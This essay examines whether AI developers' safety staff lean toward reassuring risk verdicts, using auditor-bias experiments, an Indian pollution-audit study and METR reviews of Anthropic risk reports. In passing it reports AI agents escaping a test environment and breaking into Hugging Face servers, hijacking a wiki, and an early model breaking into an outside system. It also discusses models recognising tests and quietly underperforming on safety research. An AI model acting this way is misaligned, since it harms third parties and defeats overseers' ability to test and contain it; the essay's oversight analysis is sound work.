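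The company was imaginary, and the auditors would never have to defend their answers. They also had good reason to be careful, because all had recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". A real client might therefore have more influence than the experiment suggests, although real auditors must also worry about inspectors and lawsuits. When the auditors gave their own figures instead of approving the company's, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

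Two further experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers, tested whether people believe their own biased answers. The volunteers worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of a company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenters a private valuation and earned a bonus if it came close to a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. Despite this incentive to be impartial, the advisers remained biased toward their clients. In the first of these experiments, sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers valued it at $9.8 million.

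The advisers knew that their role had affected their valuations, but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the other experiment, 57% of advisers bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the panel's, and only 25% were right.

How the advisers were paid made no significant difference. Those on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from a good deal for their client, still took the client's side. Moore and colleagues conclude that being answerable to someone with a known preference matters more than money. Their evidence that money doesn't matter is weak, because the 56 advisers were split across six conditions, and with about nine in each, only a large effect would have shown up. The evidence that people take sides even without a financial stake is stronger, and it suggests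 that a developer wouldn't get unbiased safety staff just by paying them in cash instead of shares.

The researchers chose accounting problems that the rules left open and included no clear ones for comparison, so these experiments don't show that stricter rules would have helped. The evidence for premise 4 therefore comes in two parts. Dunning's work shows that loose criteria produce more flattering answers, and Moore's shows that professionals tend to favour their own clients when the rules are unclear.

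### Moral seduction

An auditor may work with the same client for years, far longer than the hour or so an experiment lasts. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the gradual build-up of pressures that lead professionals to slant their conclusions, mostly without realizing it.

They imagine an auditor who lets a client keep an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. A year later the client goes slightly beyond the rules. Objecting now would cast doubt on last year's decision, so the auditor lets it pass. In the third year he approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping the client will fix them before the next audit. By the fourth year he has become dishonest without ever making a large decision to do so, and he and the client are covering up what they did.

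Moore and colleagues offer this sequence as a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts. In 2006, researchers still disagreed about whether consulting fees had biased auditors. The paper supports its hypothesis partly with earlier research, which found that people are more willing to approve someone else's self-serving proposal than to make one of their own. The 2010 experiment gave this point little support. Some auditors in it worked out their own figures before judging the company's, and they approved the company's accounts about as often as the other auditors did.

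The general mechanism is plausible for AI developers because they assess one model after another. Suppose a team gave last year's model ten attempts at each dangerous task and declared it safe. If the team thinks the new model needs fifty attempts, it has to consider whether ten were enough last year. Keeping the old method avoids that question, and the team can honestly say it wants results to be comparable across models.

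### How a lean and a loose method combine

A simple formula shows why the looseness of a standard matters even if people's motives stay the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer must estimate what share of dangerous requests would get past a new model's safeguards, and that its own limit is 3%. Staff with no stake in the answer would estimate m. Because the evidence is incomplete, a competent person could also defend lower figures, down to L. Staff who want the model to pass go part of the way from m to L. If b is the fraction of the distance they go, they report

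m − b(m − L)

A b of 0 means no bias, and a b of 1 means that they report the lowest figure they could defend.

Let m be 4% and b be 0.5. If the staff choose the requests and decide how to score the answers, L might be as low as 0.5%. They then report

4 − 0.5 × (4 − 0.5) = 2.25%

and the model passes. If an outside body has already fixed the requests and the scoring, L might be 3.5%. They then report

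4 − 0.5 × (4 − 3.5) = 3.75%

and the model fails. The staff and the safeguards are the same in both cases.

Under the loose method, staff with any b above about 0.29 would pass this model. Under the tight method, even staff with a b of 1 would report 3.5% and fail it. An external standard can therefore work even if assessors are biased, as long as it is tight enough that nobody can defend a figure below the limit for a model that ought to fail.

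People don't work out m and then subtract from it, and they usually never learn what m was. The formula also treats b as fixed, but a loose method might change it. Some people would be more biased if they knew nobody could prove them wrong. Others would be more cautious because they knew the method was weak, as Anthropic was in August when it cited its uncertainty as a reason for choosing the higher of two ratings.

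### Where staff could lean in a safety assessment

Staff first choose which harms and tests to include, which is similar to choosing comparable school districts. Several sets would usually be reasonable, and staff who hope for a reassuring answer may find the arguments for a less demanding set slightly more convincing.

They must also decide how hard to try to draw out what a model can do. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task on any one attempt, independently of the others. The chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is

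1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 64% for fifty. Someone could defend each of these numbers by describing a more or less patient attacker. Staff also choose which tools to give the model and whether to train it further for the task, and every hour they spend on this can only raise the score. Because there is no natural point at which to stop, a satisfying result can easily become the reason for stopping.

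People can also disagree about what counts as a pass. If a model produces a nearly complete plan with one serious mistake, an expert must decide whether the intended user would notice the mistake. The staff may have set the threshold themselves, as Anthropic did for its CoBench test.

Small biases add up across these choices. If the unbiased estimate is 4% and the choice of tests, the effort and the scoring each lower it by a tenth, the result is

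4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 2.9%

which is just under the 3% limit. A reviewer who looked at any one of these choices would find a difference of 10%, well within what competent people disagree about.

Someone then has to put the result into words. Since "low" has no agreed meaning, two people could agree on every number and still describe the result differently. A person who was careful and fair throughout the testing could still introduce bias when wording the conclusion.

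### Which way would they lean?

The formula assumes that staff want a low figure, and that may be wrong. Many people join safety teams because AI worries them. Someone who has spent years warning about a danger may find it easier to see than other people do, and may want to be proved right. If U is the highest figure that a competent person could defend, worried staff would report

m + b(U − m)

With m at 4%, b at 0.5 and U at 10%, they would report 7%. A loose standard makes this error larger, as it does the opposite error. The objection is therefore about the direction of the bias, not its likely size.

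People who worry about AI may still favour their employer. Those who think a company is reckless are less likely to apply to work there and more likely to leave. Those who stay may fear AI in general but trust their own company more than its competitors. A finding that its model is too dangerous would threaten that trust as well as the model's release. They also work every day with colleagues who want the model released. Moore and colleagues cite research in which even a superficial connection with one side led people to interpret ambiguous information in its favour. In the 2010 experiments, advisers sided with clients they had only just met.

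It also matters who chooses the final wording. A worried researcher may write the first draft, but an executive who must also consider customers and investors may approve the final version, and the researcher's caution then stays in only as far as the executive accepts it.

Another objection is that developers may gain by exaggerating danger. A model that could help design a weapon sounds like one that could help a customer design a drug. Frightening claims may also persuade governments to adopt rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. This incentive is real but applies mainly to claims about what a model can do. A company that wants to sell the model must also claim that its safeguards work. Under Anthropic's formula for risk, such a company therefore has a reason to overstate the harm a misaligned model could do and to understate the share of it that safeguards would fail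 to stop.

Even claims about capability can be biased in either direction. A developer may want to advertise a powerful model, but if its own policy requires expensive safeguards above some threshold, it also has a reason to find that the model falls just short. Readers therefore shouldn't expect every number in a safety report to be biased the same way. For the overall verdict on a model that the company wants to release, bias towards "safe enough" seems more likely, because the opposite verdict would delay or stop the release. But the case for expecting this bias is weaker than it is for financial auditors, because people who assess AI safety may have entered the field out of fear of what AI might do, and auditors seldom have a similar motive.

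### Whether having to answer for a judgement helps

People often reason better when they expect to have to justify their judgements. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected this relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In one experiment, they also predicted more accurately how someone would answer a personality test, and were less overconfident in their predictions. If developers' staff feel this kind of pressure, their b should be smaller.

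The warning helped when people received it before seeing the evidence, but made no difference when they received it after seeing the evidence and before making a judgement. A developer that commits before testing begins to publishing a report might therefore get more careful work than one that decides to publish after seeing the results.

Having to justify a judgement can also make it worse. In one experiment in Kunda's review, people who expected to defend their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details. Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, studied how adding a clearly inferior option can make a similar but better one look more attractive. Making people answerable to others did not reduce this effect and may have increased it. Asking them to consider whether they might regret the decision worked much better.

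A bigger difficulty is that the people in the experiments on accuracy mostly had no reason to prefer one answer. Kunda says this research doesn't settle what happens when someone wants both accuracy and a particular conclusion. The advisers in the 2010 experiments were in that position, and a bonus for accuracy didn't eliminate their bias.

When people do have a preference, the effect of accountability depends largely on the audience. Moore and colleagues draw on work by Philip Tetlock and Jennifer Lerner, who found that accountability works best when the audience's views are hard to guess and when people respect its expertise and need its good opinion. People who know what their audience wants tend to shift their views towards it, often without noticing. If they have already committed to a position, they look for reasons why they were right. Auditors mostly answer to clients and bosses whose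 wishes are obvious, so accountability may increase their bias.

Colleagues can also counteract bias. In *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, people playing managers could bias people playing auditors just by talking to them. The bias disappeared when the auditors belonged to groups that pressured members to conform to the group's goals. A safety team that prides itself on finding problems might protect its members from bias in the same way.

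Arthur Andersen had an internal team, the Professional Standards Group, to hold its own auditors to high standards. The group's staff may well have judged the Enron account soundly, but Andersen's most senior people overruled their recommendations. Moore and colleagues concluded that groups like this need legal protection.

Developers' safety staff know that their executives would like to release the model, but they also want the respect of other researchers, who would notice a weak argument. The experiments can't show which of these matters more to them.

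### How large the bias might be

These results can't be used to estimate b for an AI company. The gap of eight percentage points between the two groups of auditors was measured on five accounting problems chosen for their difficulty, whereas safety staff work for months on a single judgement, with far more at stake and more colleagues to correct them. Most of the experiments also date from before psychologists commonly registered their plans in advance, so the published effects may be too large for the same reason that those in published drug trials were. Moore and colleagues did at least report that two of their four predictions had failed.

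A developer could measure the effect among its own staff by repeating the auditor experiment. It would give them all the same test results from an unnamed model, tell half that the model was the company's own and half that it was a competitor's, and compare the risk ratings. The staff might recognize their own model by its writing style, so someone would have to edit the transcripts first.

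## Why bias is hard to detect from outside

Only the developer could run that experiment, and the developer would decide whether anyone else saw the results. An outsider who suspects bias has to look for it in what the developer publishes. According to premise 5, outsiders who can't redo the work rarely find bias.

### Two explanations for the same gap

Suppose a developer's staff put the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe at 1%, while well-informed outsiders put it at 5%. The staff may know something the outsiders don't, such as how well a secret safeguard works, or they may have leaned towards the answer their employer wants.

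Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing one's mind in proportion to the evidence, shows how much the gap should count:

odds of bias after = odds of bias before × P(gap, if staff are biased) / P(gap, if staff know more)

If each explanation would produce such a gap 60% of the time, the fraction is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, and the odds don't change. A critic who began at 3 to 1 in favour of bias and an admirer of the company who began at 1 to 3 should both keep their original odds, though in practice each may feel that the gap has proved them right. A wider gap would change the odds only if one explanation predicted wide gaps better than the other.

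Both explanations can also be true at once. Perhaps an unbiased person who knew everything the staff know would say 2%, and bias accounts for the further drop to 1%. The outsiders may be biased too.

Evidence can help distinguish bias from greater knowledge only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. For example, an independent team with the same access could repeat the assessment. If its figure would be higher than the staff's 80% of the time when the staff are biased, but only 20% of the time when they know more, a higher figure multiplies the odds of bias by 4. Someone who started at 50% should then be 80% confident that the staff were biased.

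### Measuring the same chimney twice

The best field evidence on repeating assessments comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the most polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons of the year and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules are strict on paper. Auditors need technical qualifications, can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

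*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that before its experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, though an audit with all the readings taken would cost about 40,000 rupees for a typical textile plant. The regulator knew that many reports were false but not which ones, so its staff mostly reviewed them as a formality.

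The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

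The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year the engineers repeated measurements at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

The legal limit for dust in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found that 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, the old system's auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new system, that share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

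Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. More honest firms joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement. Plants under the new system also polluted less by the end. Most of the reduction was at the dirtiest plants, although a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference.

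False reporting didn't stop completely. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of dust readings just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% there. Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay helped, but something else might have changed at the same time.

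Many of these auditors were apparently inventing numbers, so the experiment is weak evidence about unconscious bias. It is better evidence about detection, because a second measurement identified false readings that years of general suspicion had not. To identify them, the engineers needed access to the plant, the same equipment as the auditors, and a legal limit to compare the readings with.

Outsiders could check some of a developer's test results in the same way. Suppose staff have shaded 5 of 50 results, and an outside team repeats 10 chosen at random. The team misses all five only if they are among the 40 it didn't choose, so the chance that it repeats at least one is

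1 − (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 69%

Staff who didn't know which ten the team would pick would have a reason to be careful with all fifty.

But repeating a test can also reproduce its bias. If staff gave the model too few attempts at a dangerous task, a team following the same instructions will get the same reassuring result. A team that makes more attempts will probably get a more worrying result, but the developer can reply that the team measured something different. The engineers in Gujarat mostly avoided this problem because they and the auditors followed standard procedures for measuring the same pollutants.

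To check a developer's risk rating, such as "low", a second team would have to start from the raw evidence, choose its own tests and reach a conclusion before seeing the developer's. Even a team with full access is limited in what it can show, because models can recognize tests.

### Comparing assessors with different stakes

Financial researchers have looked for bias by comparing raters who assess the same thing but have different interests. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This pattern fits bias better than superior knowledge, although an agency may also know its biggest clients best.

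Another study they cite, by Griffin and Tang, compared two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged certain bundles of debt more accurately than the more commercially minded team that issued ratings. The difference between the teams' assessments predicted later downgrades, so in this case events helped show which team was right.

Surveys could make a similar comparison in AI by asking researchers how risky they think the technology is and who employs them. If company staff gave lower risk estimates than academics, the reason could be bias, but it could also be that company staff have better information or that the most worried researchers avoid working for AI companies.

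A better survey would ask staff at several companies to rate the risk from their own company's models and from its competitors'. Someone who is generally relaxed about AI would give low ratings to both, so the difference between the ratings would matter more than their level. If staff at every company rated their own models the safest, bias would become more likely, because they can't all be right. They might still have honest reasons, since each group has seen its own safeguards work and has only read about the others'.

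The average of many ratings can also be informative. If the outsiders' estimate of 5% is reasonable given what they know, then the estimates of better-informed and unbiased insiders should also average 5% over many models. Insiders might put the risk at 1% for nine models out of ten, and at 41% for the tenth:

(9 × 1 + 41) / 10 = 5

If staff never rate a model as more dangerous than outsiders do, this therefore suggests that either the staff are biased or the outsiders were too worried from the start. But it takes many models to establish this pattern, because in the example even unbiased staff have a 39% chance of giving nine low ratings in a row.

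Insiders' public statements don't fit the idea that a salary from an AI company makes people think AI is safe. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, report that a researcher who had just left Anthropic said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that US lawmakers responded by calling for new rules. Cotra writes that some researchers and leaders in the industry now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing down soon.

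People who speak out may not be typical of their colleagues. They also mostly talk about where AI is heading, whereas a risk report is about particular models. People who fear AI in general may still trust their own company, so a survey only about AI in general would miss this kind of bias.

### Waiting to see what happens

One quiet year is almost no evidence that the risk of a catastrophe is low, and a run of safe releases is only a little more informative. If every release carries the same independent risk p, the chance that ten in a row go well is (1 − p)¹⁰. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

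p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Ten releases without a catastrophe are therefore still compatible with a risk of about 26% per release. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes

ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

independent releases without a catastrophe. At one release a month, that would take about 250 years.

Real releases would be even less informative, because they aren't independent trials of the same thing. A developer uses similar methods each time, so a hidden flaw could affect every model. Newer models are also more capable, so a safe record with weaker ones may not carry over.

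Smaller predictions could build up a record much faster. Before each release, a developer could publish the probability of specific failures, such as outsiders getting past a certain filter within a month. Suppose it gave 20 such failures a 5% chance each, and 6 of them happened. If the 5% figures were right and the events were independent, 6 or more failures would happen only about once in 3,000 times. Readers would know that the developer was too optimistic, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was bias or ignorance.

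### Hearing from people inside

An employee who was present when the company settled on a rating could explain how it was reached, but speaking up can be costly. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had to choose between nearly $2 million in shares and his freedom to criticize the company. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI, and the company backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report violations of the law, were little help to him or to others with similar concerns, because the risks they feared weren't illegal.

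California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who is eligible, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI explains that California law generally protects employees who go to the government or raise a concern inside their company, but not those who go to the press or a private group. Bullock thinks it probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, because an employee could then hand trade secrets to any group that called itself one. But METR, which does some of the most detailed outside work on frontier models, is also a private group.

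The limits of this protection mattered around October 1, 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. In July the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's independent investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

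*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the researchers' side. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and he replies that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her the access for recruiting and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. In a joint letter, the three researchers denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

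OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and didn't link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which any company would have ordinary security reasons to protect.

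The public statements hardly help an outsider decide between these accounts. A company that wanted to get rid of troublesome staff would probably accuse them of mishandling information, and so would a company whose staff really had mishandled it. People dismissed for a real breach might also believe that their safety work was the cause. Access records and records of how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other employees would be better evidence, but OpenAI holds both.

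An earlier case is also hard for outsiders to judge. In January OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

The dismissals could make other employees less willing to speak even if OpenAI's account is right. The three researchers say their former colleagues are already afraid. If so, outsiders should find the silence of OpenAI's staff less reassuring. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding a serious problem, and staff never raise false alarms. If staff would expose a real problem 60% of the time, silence lowers the 10% to

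0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4%

If fear cuts the 60% to 20%, silence lowers it only to about 8%.

Better legal protection for whistleblowers would help expose lies more than it would help expose unconscious bias. An employee who sees a colleague delete a bad result has something definite to report. When a team is biased without noticing, each choice has a reasonable justification, and the potential whistleblower may have agreed with all of them. In that case, insiders could usefully reveal disagreements, such as who argued for a higher rating and why they lost. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a little of this in August, when it reported that its senior people had disagreed about the rating.

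### What incidents and public use can show

Outsiders may seem better able to spot problems than this suggests, because millions of people use these models and some failures become public. The Hugging Face break-in showed that OpenAI's test environment could not reliably contain its agents. Independent researchers then revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site. Nolan reports that by early October the company had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity".

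Public use is also a good test of claims about common behaviour. Users can find out whether a filter blocks a particular kind of request, or how often a released model makes things up. If people checked three million independent conversations without seeing a particular behaviour, they could be 95% confident that it occurred less than about once per million conversations, by the same calculation as for releases.

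Premise 5 is therefore too strong if it means that outsiders seldom find errors. They can often show that a specific claim is false without redoing the developer's assessment. But they can't tell from an incident whether the people who failed to foresee it were biased, careless or unlucky.

Outsiders largely can't check other claims. The public can't use an unreleased model, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Customers are also unlikely to see misalignment that appears only when a model has access to important systems inside its developer. A model that quietly put too little effort into safety research might never cause a visible incident, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence that no model is doing this.

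Developers also control much of what outsiders learn about incidents. OpenAI reportedly knew about the hijacked wiki for months before the researchers revealed it. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked the company when it had learned that its agents might have used other sites to coordinate, and why it hadn't disclosed this. Representative Casar's office (2026) had already asked for the logs of several incidents in August. OpenAI's reply revealed significant security errors, according to Casar, but did not include the logs. Without the logs, outsiders can establish that some agents escaped but can't count how many others tried and failed. They would need both numbers to estimate the risk.

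## What outside reviews of developers' risk reports have found

METR is one of the few outside groups that have read material a frontier developer leaves out of its published risk reports. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. If premise 4 is right that a developer's staff lean towards reassuring answers, most of the mistakes METR found should have made the models look safer than the evidence warranted. If premise 5 is right, METR should have needed unpublished material to find those mistakes.

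Most of this evidence is about Anthropic because the company publishes more of its reasoning for others to review than its competitors do. This doesn't show that Anthropic is more biased than they are, since reviewers can't find errors such as a miscounted survey in work that a company doesn't publish.

### Two reports on sabotage

In the October 2025 pilot report, Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low, but not fully negligible". Sabotage here means a misaligned model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They argued that the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably cover their tracks while doing them, and were unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted across conversations.

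For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the full report, a draft of an internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, and samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests. It also interviewed key Anthropic employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report. METR agreed that the models were unreliable at complex tasks, but only "mostly" agreed with the report's other two claims. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of misaligned reasoning without the report's tests making this obvious, though METR thought this unlikely given the model's limited abilities.

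Some of METR's smaller objections were that Anthropic's evidence didn't support its conclusions. Anthropic had cited the ease of tricking Opus 4 into ignoring its rules as one sign that the model couldn't carry out complex plans. METR replied that this was barely evidence at all, since a capable model can also be gullible. Anthropic had also reported that Opus 4 made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes. METR thought the model might manage software tasks of an hour or more with enough expensive computing around it, but considered even an hour far below the level needed for dangerous sabotage.

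METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, in wording as imprecise as Anthropic's own. It calls the risk "low" in the summary of its review but agrees in the body that the risk is "very low".

An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues, 6 of them significant. The published version lists 12, 3 of them significant, largely because Anthropic had fixed problems that METR pointed out. The fixes improved the report, but anyone who counted the faults in the published review would have underestimated how many were in Anthropic's draft. In 2026 METR started publishing two reviews of each report, one of the version it first received and one of the version it expected after corrections, and told readers to rely on the first.

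Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 reached the same verdict, that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR saw the unredacted report, including five passages missing from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its March review, METR agreed with the verdict but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly disputed how sensitive the alignment tests were. Opus 4.6 may have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so it suspected there was more. METR said it was more confident in the verdict because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

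That last reason looks weaker now. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's real computer system during a cybersecurity test that someone had connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic didn't know this until August, so METR couldn't have known it in March. The break-in happened before the model's release, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use. But the lack of known major incidents is only strong evidence if people have searched for them thoroughly.

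Anthropic found the break-in partly because it was preparing for a check by METR. In July it had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff noticed the search had missed a batch of records only when they were collecting material to send to METR, which had not yet read anything. The batch contained the break-in, the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

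### The survey of 16 staff

By February 2026, Anthropic's models scored so high on most of its tests of independent work that the tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees to decide whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could, and rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

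METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how Anthropic arrived at a count of zero. Five of the 16 people had initially given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had, on reflection, lowered their view of the model's abilities. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. According to METR, an accurate summary would have been that one person didn't answer directly and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

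Correcting the count changes one answer in 16. METR had larger doubts about what the survey could show, because the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box. All 16 respondents could therefore have sincerely chosen that option even if the risk was far too high to call very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any number.

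The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff were told at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level. The table with the crucial question had a label about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR recommended neutral wording.

Anthropic also followed up only with the people who had given worrying answers. This can distort the result even if every follow-up is fair. Suppose 8 of 16 employees think the model could do the job and 8 don't, and 2 people in each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. The mistakes cancel out, so the count is still 8 to 8. The company then questions only the 8 who ticked the worrying box. Two of them explain that they misread the question, and correcting their answers changes the count to 6 to 10, which is less accurate than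 the original count.

METR classed the one-sided follow-up as a minor issue. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic also hadn't hidden the follow-up, since it had described the five initial answers in the technical document it published with the model, but the risk report gave only the final result.

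Another of METR's significant objections was to the logic, because ruling out full automation of research wasn't enough. Even if AI can't replace researchers completely, it might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. Progress could then speed up enormously, with many of the same dangers.

METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, and that from that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion. It still accepted that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested the model couldn't do such research and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a scientific field. Similarly, inspectors of company audits often fault the evidence behind an auditor's opinion even though the accounts turn out to need no correction.

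### Agreeing for other reasons

On October 20, Jurkovic and colleagues published what they describe as a relatively lightweight review of Anthropic's August claim that the risk from misalignment was "low." Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the training meant to align the models and to the safeguards meant to contain them.

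The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In March, May and October, METR agreed with Anthropic's verdicts partly or mainly for reasons that Anthropic's own arguments didn't supply. This agreement makes the verdicts more credible, but not the methods Anthropic used to reach them. The reasons also may not apply to later models, because a model's limited abilities and uneventful public record can't be assumed of its successor. Developers need their methods most for models that are capable enough to do serious harm.

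### Just under two

The November 5 review covered automated research again. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold in its safety framework.

METR read the private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. Brinsa (2026) describes METR's comparison of the private and public versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

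Both descriptions fit 1.97, but they give readers different ideas of how close Anthropic was to its threshold. As a hypothetical example, if the uncertainty around 1.97 follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20%, there is about a 47% chance that the true factor is above 2. If Anthropic was right that the estimate was too high, and the curve should be centered on 1.8, the chance is still about 29%. A reader told only "not yet" would be unlikely to guess that the chance was this high.

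The doubt that Anthropic left out of its summary was the most useful information for anyone trying to judge whether the company was about to cross its own threshold. Anthropic can reasonably reply that its best guess was below two and that a summary has to give the best guess.

This case fits premise 4 less well than it first seems to. Motivated reasoning affects what people let themselves believe, but the staff who wrote the private version had considered the unwelcome possibility and written it down. The public version left out their caution. Someone may have wanted a more comfortable sentence, or just a shorter one, or thought the full passage revealed too much to competitors.

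METR still accepted the rating of "low", even though it thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate assessment published the same day, noted that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. After reading that assessment, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR but took no part in the project and didn't see the unredacted text. That week, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The filing described a later period than the August report, so it doesn't prove that "not yet" was wrong in July.

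### Which way the faults point

METR's main criticisms concern factual errors, conclusions without enough supporting evidence, and choices about what to tell readers and how to word it.

| Fault | Review | Kind | Effect on apparent risk | Did METR use unpublished material to find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing survey answer counted as a no | May 2026 | Fact | Lower | Yes |
| Gullibility treated as a sign of weak abilities | October 2025 | Inference | Lower | No |
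| Alignment tests trusted too far | March 2026 | Inference | Lower | Partly |
| Lowest survey answer covered everything below 50% | May 2026 | Inference | Lower | Yes |
| Follow-up only with worried staff | May 2026 | Inference | Lower | Partly |
| Staff opinion used to measure AI's abilities | May 2026 | Inference | Unclear | No |
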